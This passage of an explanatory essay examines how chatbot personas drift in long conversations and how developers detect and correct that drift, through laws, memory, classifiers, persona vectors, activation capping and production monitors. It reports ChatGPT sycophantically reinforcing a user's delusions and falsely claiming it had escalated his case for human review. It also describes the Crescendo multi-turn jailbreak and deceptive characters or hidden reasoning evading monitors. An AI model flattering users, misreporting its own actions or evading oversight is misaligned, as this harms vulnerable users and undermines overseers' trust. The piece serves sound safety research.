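Three weeks later, in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, the model might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period give an answer that goes against the safeguards. This admission is important because OpenAI can see how people use its product. But OpenAI didn't say how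 often this happens, and a lapse in safety need not involve a new character.

A reminder to take a break directly affects only the user, unless the software also adds the message to the model's context. Otherwise the model's input does not change, and a user who clicks "Keep chatting" gets the reply that would have come anyway. Even a night's sleep makes no difference to the model if the user returns to the same conversation, though the break could help if the user comes back calmer and writes something different. By contrast, the short exchange in *ContextEcho* restored the models' guarded manner because it was part of their input.

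### Interruptions required by law

California was among the first states to require such reminders. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots used only for customer service, some video game characters and simple voice assistants. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default show a notice at least every three hours of continuing interaction, reminding the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

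Other states have followed with variations. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) sets out how often each law requires a reminder that the user is talking to an AI:

| States | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island | Every three hours | Every three hours |
| California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | No regular reminder | Every three hours |
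| Connecticut, Washington | Every three hours | Every hour |

New York's law has applied since 5 November 2025, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Oregon's and Washington's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* notes that Oregon's notice, like California's, must suggest a break, while Washington's hourly notice to minors need not, even though it is more frequent.

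Roose's whole session with Bing took about two hours, so a three-hour rule would not have interrupted it. The draft of China's rules on human-like AI services would have made companies ask users to take a break after two hours of continuous use (SiliconANGLE, December 2025). The rules that came into force on 15 July 2026 also address the chatbot's conduct, including by forbidding companies to cater excessively to users or induce emotional dependency, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026).

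California has since gone beyond reminders. On 10 September 2026 the governor signed a law named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1119* (2026) amends the same section of the code that contains the three-hour reminder. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. Some adults' conversations may therefore be restricted too.

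A time limit reduces how long a young person spends with a chatbot, which may be reason enough to have one. But it affects a deviant persona only if the next session starts with an empty context. If the user can reopen the same conversation the next day, the persona's earlier replies will still be in the context.

### Conversations that the model ends

In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer apps, mainly as a precaution in case models have welfare that matters morally. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 tended to end harmful conversations when it could, mostly after users persisted with abuse or harmful requests despite repeated refusals. Claude may end a conversation only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. Anthropic tells it not to end a conversation when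 someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

Claude's threshold for ending a conversation seems to be high. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* reports that the model kept chatting when a reporter tried to trigger the feature.

The ability to end conversations has an obvious weakness as a remedy for deviant characters, because it relies on the Assistant's judgement when that judgement is in doubt. Claude can end a conversation in which it has kept refusing requests, but a model that has come to share a user's delusion, or is declaring its love, has no evident reason to stop. Ending a conversation can also be part of the bad behaviour, as when Bing's chatbot ended one with a reporter who had called it Sydney.

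The options users have after a conversation ends are more promising. They can start a new chat immediately, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Anthropic allows this editing so that users don't lose important long-running conversations. The new branch keeps everything before the edited message and drops everything after it. If a character went wrong at turn 40, a user could return to turn 39 and keep most of the work, which a turn cap would not allow. But a user who liked the changed character could also branch from a point where it was already established.

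### Memory that outlasts a restart

A restart removes a persona only if nothing carries it into the next conversation. In February 2023, restarting a Bing chat cleared everything. By the time Microsoft dropped Bing's waiting list, it was moving from single-use chat sessions to ones that could span several sittings. Many chatbots now keep notes about their users, which the software adds to the context of later conversations. Companion apps depend on this because people expect a friend to remember earlier conversations.

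Suppose the tenant's chatbot saves a note that the landlord is dishonest and the flatmate naive. When the tenant starts a new conversation, the suspicious remarks are gone, but the conclusions drawn from them are in the context before the first message. They also look more reliable, because a reader of the old conversation could see that the chatbot had made them up from a late reply about a boiler, whereas in the note they appear as facts about the tenant's life.

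In Vaid's experiment with cheating agents, about four-fifths of the effect of seeing an accepted cheat disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Those notes were about programming, and notes about a relationship might preserve more of a character. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' study, agents that had written their cause into files could resume it after losing their context. But none of the memory settings in the ANCHOR audit consistently preserved even the intended persona.

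Restarting a conversation carries its own risk, because a request can look innocent if the model has forgotten a dangerous intention the user revealed earlier. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In tests across several conversations, the updates improved the rate of safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some probably contain mistakes that a restart would not remove.

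OpenAI gives the model more history and trains it to use that history well, which is close to the opposite of a turn cap. This seems to have worked within long conversations too, where safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The tests covered acute risk and did not measure hostility or other persona traits.

### Measuring the benefit and the cost

OpenAI gave no figures on effectiveness when it introduced break reminders, and neither did Anthropic when it let its models end conversations. Microsoft's posts about its conversation caps give none either. Later improvements are hard to attribute to these measures. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer and more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder. But besides adding reminders, OpenAI had retrained the model to recognise distress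 and was sending some sensitive conversations to safer models. The score is for the model's replies, so it mostly reflects the training.

A developer that did measure a cap's effect could mislead itself by counting the conversations that contain a hostile reply. In the example with the 1% deviant, about 10.4% of 100-turn conversations contain at least one, compared with 0.9% of five-turn conversations. A five-turn cap would therefore appear to cut the problem by more than 90%, even though users who still chatted for 100 turns across several conversations would receive as many hostile replies as before. A fair test would randomly assign users to different caps and count hostile replies per user, including those in conversations started after reaching the cap.

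Capping conversation length would mostly interrupt people whose conversations were going well. Suppose 1% of a service's million conversations would pass 25 turns, and 1% of those would turn hostile. A cap of 25 turns would prevent at most 100 hostile conversations and interrupt 9,900 harmless ones, and a cap of five would interrupt far more. Each interrupted user would lose context that was probably useful. In *Beyond the Final Prompt*, answers that drew on the full conversation were more satisfying to users six times as often as they were less satisfying.

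For a few users, the interruption could be dangerous. Someone who has spent an hour describing a crisis may not want to explain it all again to a chatbot that has no record of it. Anthropic allows for this by making an exception for people at risk. A fixed cap has no such exception and would cut them off at the same turn as any other user.

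## Detecting and correcting a character during the conversation

Correcting a character during the conversation would avoid the drawbacks of restarts and turn caps, if the developer could tell which conversations needed correction. In *ContextEcho*, a short inserted exchange reversed a mild change of manner without a restart. To correct a hostile character, or one that feeds a user's delusions, a developer would need a reliable way to detect it and a correction strong enough to overcome the influence of the character's earlier replies.

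### Filters that read the whole conversation

A filter that checks one message at a time can miss a slow change, as Microsoft found with the Crescendo attack. According to *How Microsoft discovers and mitigates evolving attacks against AI guardrails*, a post from April 2024, Microsoft's standard filters found no harmful intent in the individual prompts, and keyword searches were not enough either, so it adapted its filters to read the whole conversation so far. Giving existing detectors this longer context, with no other improvement, "significantly reduced" Crescendo's effectiveness, though the post gives no figures.

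This need not conflict with Bullwinkel and colleagues' finding that more history made a harmful reply look more harmless in the model's own activations. The chatbot uses the earlier turns to write a helpful next reply, while a detector uses them to assess where the conversation is heading. Microsoft also added a separate detection system trained on examples of attacks, partly because such a system does not follow malicious instructions aimed at the chatbot. Similarly, a second model that has not been writing in a character's voice should be less likely to continue in it.

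Microsoft's filters screen for harmful intent, which Roose's messages to Bing mostly lacked. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tests a method closer to monitoring character. It uses Claude Opus 4.1 to look for signs of a parasocial relationship, a one-sided emotional bond between a user and a chatbot. At each turn, the evaluator scores the user's message and the chatbot's reply separately, using the full earlier dialogue as context. Scoring the user's message first gives the developer a chance to act before the chatbot answers. In Roose's session, such an evaluator might have flagged his message "i trust you and i like you!" before Bing declared its love. The researchers describe their work as a feasibility study and conclude that a general-purpose model can help flag such cues.

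An evaluator that rereads the whole conversation at every turn needs much more computation than a filter that reads each turn once. In a 100-turn conversation with turns of equal length, the evaluator reads the equivalent of 5,050 turns, while the filter reads 100. A developer could reduce the computation by running the evaluator only every tenth turn, but would then notice some changes later.

### A million words with ChatGPT

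Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025), tried classifiers on a real conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks. Over nearly a month, ChatGPT had convinced Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. It had also told him that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet, and that signals from his future self showed he could not die. Adler analysed more than a million words of transcript, with Brooks's permission, in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025).

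Adler tested ChatGPT's replies to Brooks with classifiers that OpenAI had developed with the MIT Media Lab to study users' emotional well-being. Futurism reports that the classifiers flagged more than 85% of the replies for "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% for affirming his "uniqueness". According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, these figures come from one sample of 200 messages, and OpenAI had not committed to using the classifiers in practice when it released them in March 2025.

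The results suggest that OpenAI already had tools that could have flagged this conversation while it was happening, but they don't show how well those tools distinguish dangerous conversations from ordinary ones. Adler knew this conversation had gone wrong, and a chatbot that is too agreeable with everyone might also score high in harmless chats. To set a threshold, OpenAI would have to run the classifiers on ordinary conversations as well.

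If a classifier flags 40% of replies in ordinary chats, one flag means very little, but 170 flags in 200 replies would stand out from the usual 80. Counting flags over a whole conversation can therefore be useful even if the classifier is unreliable on any single reply. To tell whether ChatGPT became more agreeable over the month, one would have to compare samples from the beginning, middle and end rather than rely on one sample.

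ChatGPT's account of its own actions was unreliable. When Brooks realised what had happened, he told it to report the conversation to OpenAI. It said it would escalate the matter, and later said the conversation was marked for human review as a "high-severity incident". OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot trigger such a review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and the memories it had stored. Even an accurate alarm would have helped him only if OpenAI had also arranged for a person or an automatic system to act on it.

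### Monitoring traits in the activations

A developer can also look for a character in the model's activations. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues extract a direction for a trait from a description of it. According to Lu and colleagues, developers can use these persona vectors to monitor and steer traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up, and to detect changes in character after further training. In the tenant's conversation, a developer could project each reply's activations onto a direction for suspicion and watch whether the projection rose.

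A persona vector can identify a specific problematic trait, but only if someone thought of that trait beforehand. The Assistant Axis can reveal many kinds of departure from the default character, but not which kind has occurred. Lu and colleagues suggest using projections on the axis to monitor deployed models in real time, in addition to testing their behaviour.

The two methods gave similar results in Qwen 3 32B. Yoo and colleagues used Chen, Arditi and colleagues' method to build a vector for the Assistant by contrasting it with five roles from the far end of the Assistant Axis. The vector had a cosine similarity of 0.831 with the published axis.

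They also built such vectors in other languages. Vectors for languages with plenty of training text had an average similarity of 0.918 with the English vector, compared with 0.713 for languages with little. The average length also fell, from 17.5 to 8.9, so the model's activations for the Assistant and the contrasting roles were only about half as far apart in the second group. If replies vary as much in every language, a change of character would be harder to distinguish from ordinary variation in Swahili than in Spanish. Developers of a monitor would at least have to set a separate alarm threshold for each language.

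### Three ways to remind a model of its persona

Once a monitor finds a problem, the simplest correction is to add text to the context. Leins and colleagues compared three kinds of text in their 1,200 conversations with simulated students. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played students with severe or moderate ADHD. The same four models rated 18 symptoms, for a total score from 0 to 54. Without correction, the average score fell from 27.5 after four messages to 7.6 after 28.

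One correction repeated the student model's full description. Another was a two-sentence instruction to remember the persona in the system prompt and continue in a way that reflected it. For the last, a separate DeepSeek model read the description, the latest four messages and a table comparing each symptom's current rating with its first. It then wrote two to four sentences on what the student should change. If the student had become too calm, for example, the instruction might be to show more restlessness in the situation under discussion.

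The researchers also compared two ways of timing the corrections. On the fixed schedule, software inserted the text after messages 8, 16 and 24. With monitored timing, it checked the score five times and inserted the text whenever the score was at least about 4.3 points from its first value. The researchers tested the specific corrections only with monitored timing. The text always applied only to the next reply, and the conversation partner never saw it.

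| Correction | Timing | First score | Last score | Reduction in the rate of drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Full description | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description | Monitored | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Short reminder | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder | Monitored | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Specific correction | Monitored | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The last column covers only the part of the conversation after message 8, because no correction could take effect earlier. In that part, students who received specific corrections lost about 0.3 points per check, or roughly 1.6 points by the end. They lost 7.7 points over the whole conversation, most of them before the first correction. That total is about 61% less than the uncorrected students lost, still a large improvement but smaller than 87%.

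Monitored timing had no overall advantage over the fixed schedule. The monitor could trigger a correction only after the persona had drifted, and drift was so common that monitoring usually led to more corrections than the schedule did. The median was four repeats of the description or five short reminders, compared with three on the schedule. Leins and colleagues conclude that monitoring seems more useful for deciding what to correct than when to correct it.

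The timing result may not carry over to deviant personas. Nearly all the simulated students needed help, so there was little to gain from choosing the right moment. If only one conversation in a thousand produces a hostile character, corrections on a fixed schedule would mostly go to chatbots that were behaving well, and a monitor that detected the hostile ones could be much more useful.

The benefit of repeating the description seems to have been brief. On the fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.82 points from one check to the next when the software had repeated the description in between, and fell by 5.19 when it had not. Part of this gap comes from the steep early decline, which happened before any correction. In separate runs, five repeats did slightly better than three, but worse than the specific corrections.

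### What the 87% result leaves open

Unlike the other corrections, the specific ones drew on the recent conversation, the symptom ratings and a second model, and the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered. The researchers also used the same 18 symptoms to write the corrections and to measure success, so the monitor may have led the student model to display these symptoms without making it a more convincing student. The judges agreed closely with each other, but no human checked whether their ratings were right.

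Leins and colleagues also used each conversation's first score as the target. A monitor with such a target would preserve any deviant character already present in the opening replies. A developer trying to preserve the Assistant should therefore take the target from separate, ordinary conversations.

These corrections were meant to keep an assigned persona in place, whereas correcting a deviant character means removing one. That could be easier, because the model's training already pulls it towards the Assistant, or harder, because a user who enjoys the character may keep encouraging it, unlike Leins and colleagues' simulated friend, which did not react to the corrections.

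Specific corrections probably do have one advantage with deviant personas. A general reminder to be helpful might have little effect on the tenant's chatbot, because warning someone about a dishonest landlord looks helpful. A specific correction could be that nothing in the conversation supports the claim that the plumber reports to the landlord, and that the model should stick to what the tenant has said.

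### Putting a floor under the Assistant

Lu and colleagues correct the activations directly, without adding any text. Their method, activation capping, leaves an activation unchanged if it is close enough to the Assistant and otherwise moves it back along the Assistant Axis. At each chosen layer and for every token, it updates the activation h as follows:

h ← h − v·min(⟨h,v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis at that layer, scaled to a length of 1, and ⟨h,v⟩ is the projection of h onto the axis. The lowest projection allowed is τ, so the "cap" is a lower limit. Suppose τ is 5. If the projection is 2, the difference is −3, and the minimum of that and 0 is −3. Subtracting −3v adds 3v, which raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the difference is 2, so the minimum is 0 and the activation doesn't change.

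Lu and colleagues found that they had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect. They chose eight of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80, all in the second half of the network. Of the values of τ they tried, one close to the Assistant's average projection gave the best balance between safety and ability. Some ordinary replies must fall below that average, so the method probably gives many of them a small push too.

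With the best settings, harmful answers to the 1,100 prompts that assigned a harmful persona fell by nearly 60%. A rate of 80%, for example, would fall to about 32%. Scores did not fall on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings raised them slightly. The researchers chose the settings using these results, so the benefit might be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

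They also replayed their example conversations with capping on and the same user messages. Qwen still accepted the role of an inside-information broker, but it refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. In another conversation, a user was afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience. Without capping, Qwen promised to be with the user forever and supported a plan to cut off contact with everyone else. With capping, it still offered comfort but encouraged the user to connect with other people. In the conversation where Llama had encouraged a user to leave the world behind, the capped model recognised the messages as signs of serious distress.

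These replays show that capping can prevent a harmful character from developing, but they don't test whether it can remove an established one. Capping was active from the first message, so the later context contained measured replies instead of harmful ones. To test repair, researchers could leave the model uncapped for 40 turns, then switch capping on while keeping all the earlier replies. They could then switch it off again to see whether the character returned. Testing with live users would also be more realistic than replaying fixed messages, since someone who wanted a special relationship might push harder after a cooler reply.

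### False alarms and fiction

Monitors for rare problems produce many false alarms. Suppose a service has a million conversations, 1,000 of which contain a deviant persona, and a monitor catches 80% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. The monitor would raise 800 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. If it instead had a 1% chance of a false alarm at every turn, and errors at different turns were independent, about 63% of harmless 100-turn conversations would trigger at least one. The correction therefore has to be mild enough for people who did not need it. Adding a sentence of guidance disrupts a harmless conversation much less than restarting it.

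Fiction is likely to cause many of these errors. A novelist may ask a chatbot to write as a murderer for fifty turns, and a game may need a villain who lies. A classifier that processes the whole conversation can detect that the user asked for the character. A monitor based on the Assistant Axis has less information, because harmless role-play also lowers the projection. In the replay with the broker, capping did not stop the role-play, which is encouraging, but none of the four ability tests measured the quality of fiction or acting.

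A stricter Assistant might also become colder. Lu and colleagues suspected that capping could weaken emotional intelligence, so they tested for this and found no loss. But a model could answer all 171 of the test's problems well and still seem distant to someone in distress. The researchers do not claim that the capped replies to vulnerable users were the best possible.

### Harm that the axis does not register

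Capping cannot correct a difference that lies entirely off the axis. In the earlier two-number example, replies at (5, 3) and (2, −1) both scored 2.2. If τ were 3, the method would add 0.8v to each, and they would remain as far apart as before. Capping would likewise push the angel and the demon from the role experiment back by about the same amount. If most of what makes the demon harmful lies in other directions, much of it could remain. Capping often helps anyway, as the fall of nearly 60% shows, but it leaves many harmful answers.

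In other cases, capping might not act because the projection never drops to the floor. This could happen in a Crescendo conversation, with an Assistant that politely agrees with a delusion, or with a deceptive character that imitates the Assistant well. A developer could add a persona vector for sycophancy or deceit and set limits on that too. But each new limit creates another chance of false alarms, and nobody can prepare a vector for a trait they haven't thought of.

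Capping also requires control over the model's activations while it runs, which companies that build products on someone else's closed model do not have. These companies, and researchers who use such a model through an API, can still insert reminders or corrections as text. Lu and colleagues describe using capping in real products as an open challenge, even for the companies that train the models.

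### Monitors and corrections in use

Reading activations on a large scale is already practical. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a production-grade system in which a probe on Claude's activations screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger stage, which combines the probe with a classifier that checks both sides of the conversation. In tests with human attackers, checking both sides cut successful attacks by more than half. This helps, for instance, when a user has told the model to call dangerous chemicals food flavourings, because the reply looks innocent without the request.

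During a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system refused only 0.05% of harmless queries. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.0. The first stage can raise more false alarms without annoying users because it only passes an exchange on for a closer look. A monitor for deviant characters could use the same arrangement. But Anthropic built this system to block dangerous requests, especially about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so a hostile or clinging chatbot might never trigger it.

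Anthropic can also automatically add corrective instructions to Claude's system prompt during a conversation if a classifier detects that the user may be trying to produce spam or malware. This resembles Leins and colleagues' monitored corrections, but its purpose is to prevent misuse rather than preserve a persona.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has used the model that held a conversation to assess it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how software adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies. Claude then reports whether the conversation contains a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm is involved, whether it refused and how urgently a person should review the conversation. This takes little extra compute because the model reuses stored results from processing the conversation instead of reading it again.

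On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures are for misuse by users. Self-assessment has a weakness as a monitor of character, because the model makes its assessment in the same context that produced the deviant persona. A model that has spent a month telling a user he is a genius might well report that nothing is wrong. One could measure this by giving the same transcripts to a separate model and comparing the two assessments as the conversations grow longer.

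Methods that rely on a model's words may also become less dependable. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a deceptive character planned without writing out its reasoning, a classifier could read the whole transcript and find nothing suspicious.

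This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritises monitors that inspect activations directly. Some of its tools translate activations into readable text, an approach that Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced in May. Unlike a persona vector, such a translation might reveal a trait or an aim that nobody thought to look for. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools in production, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.
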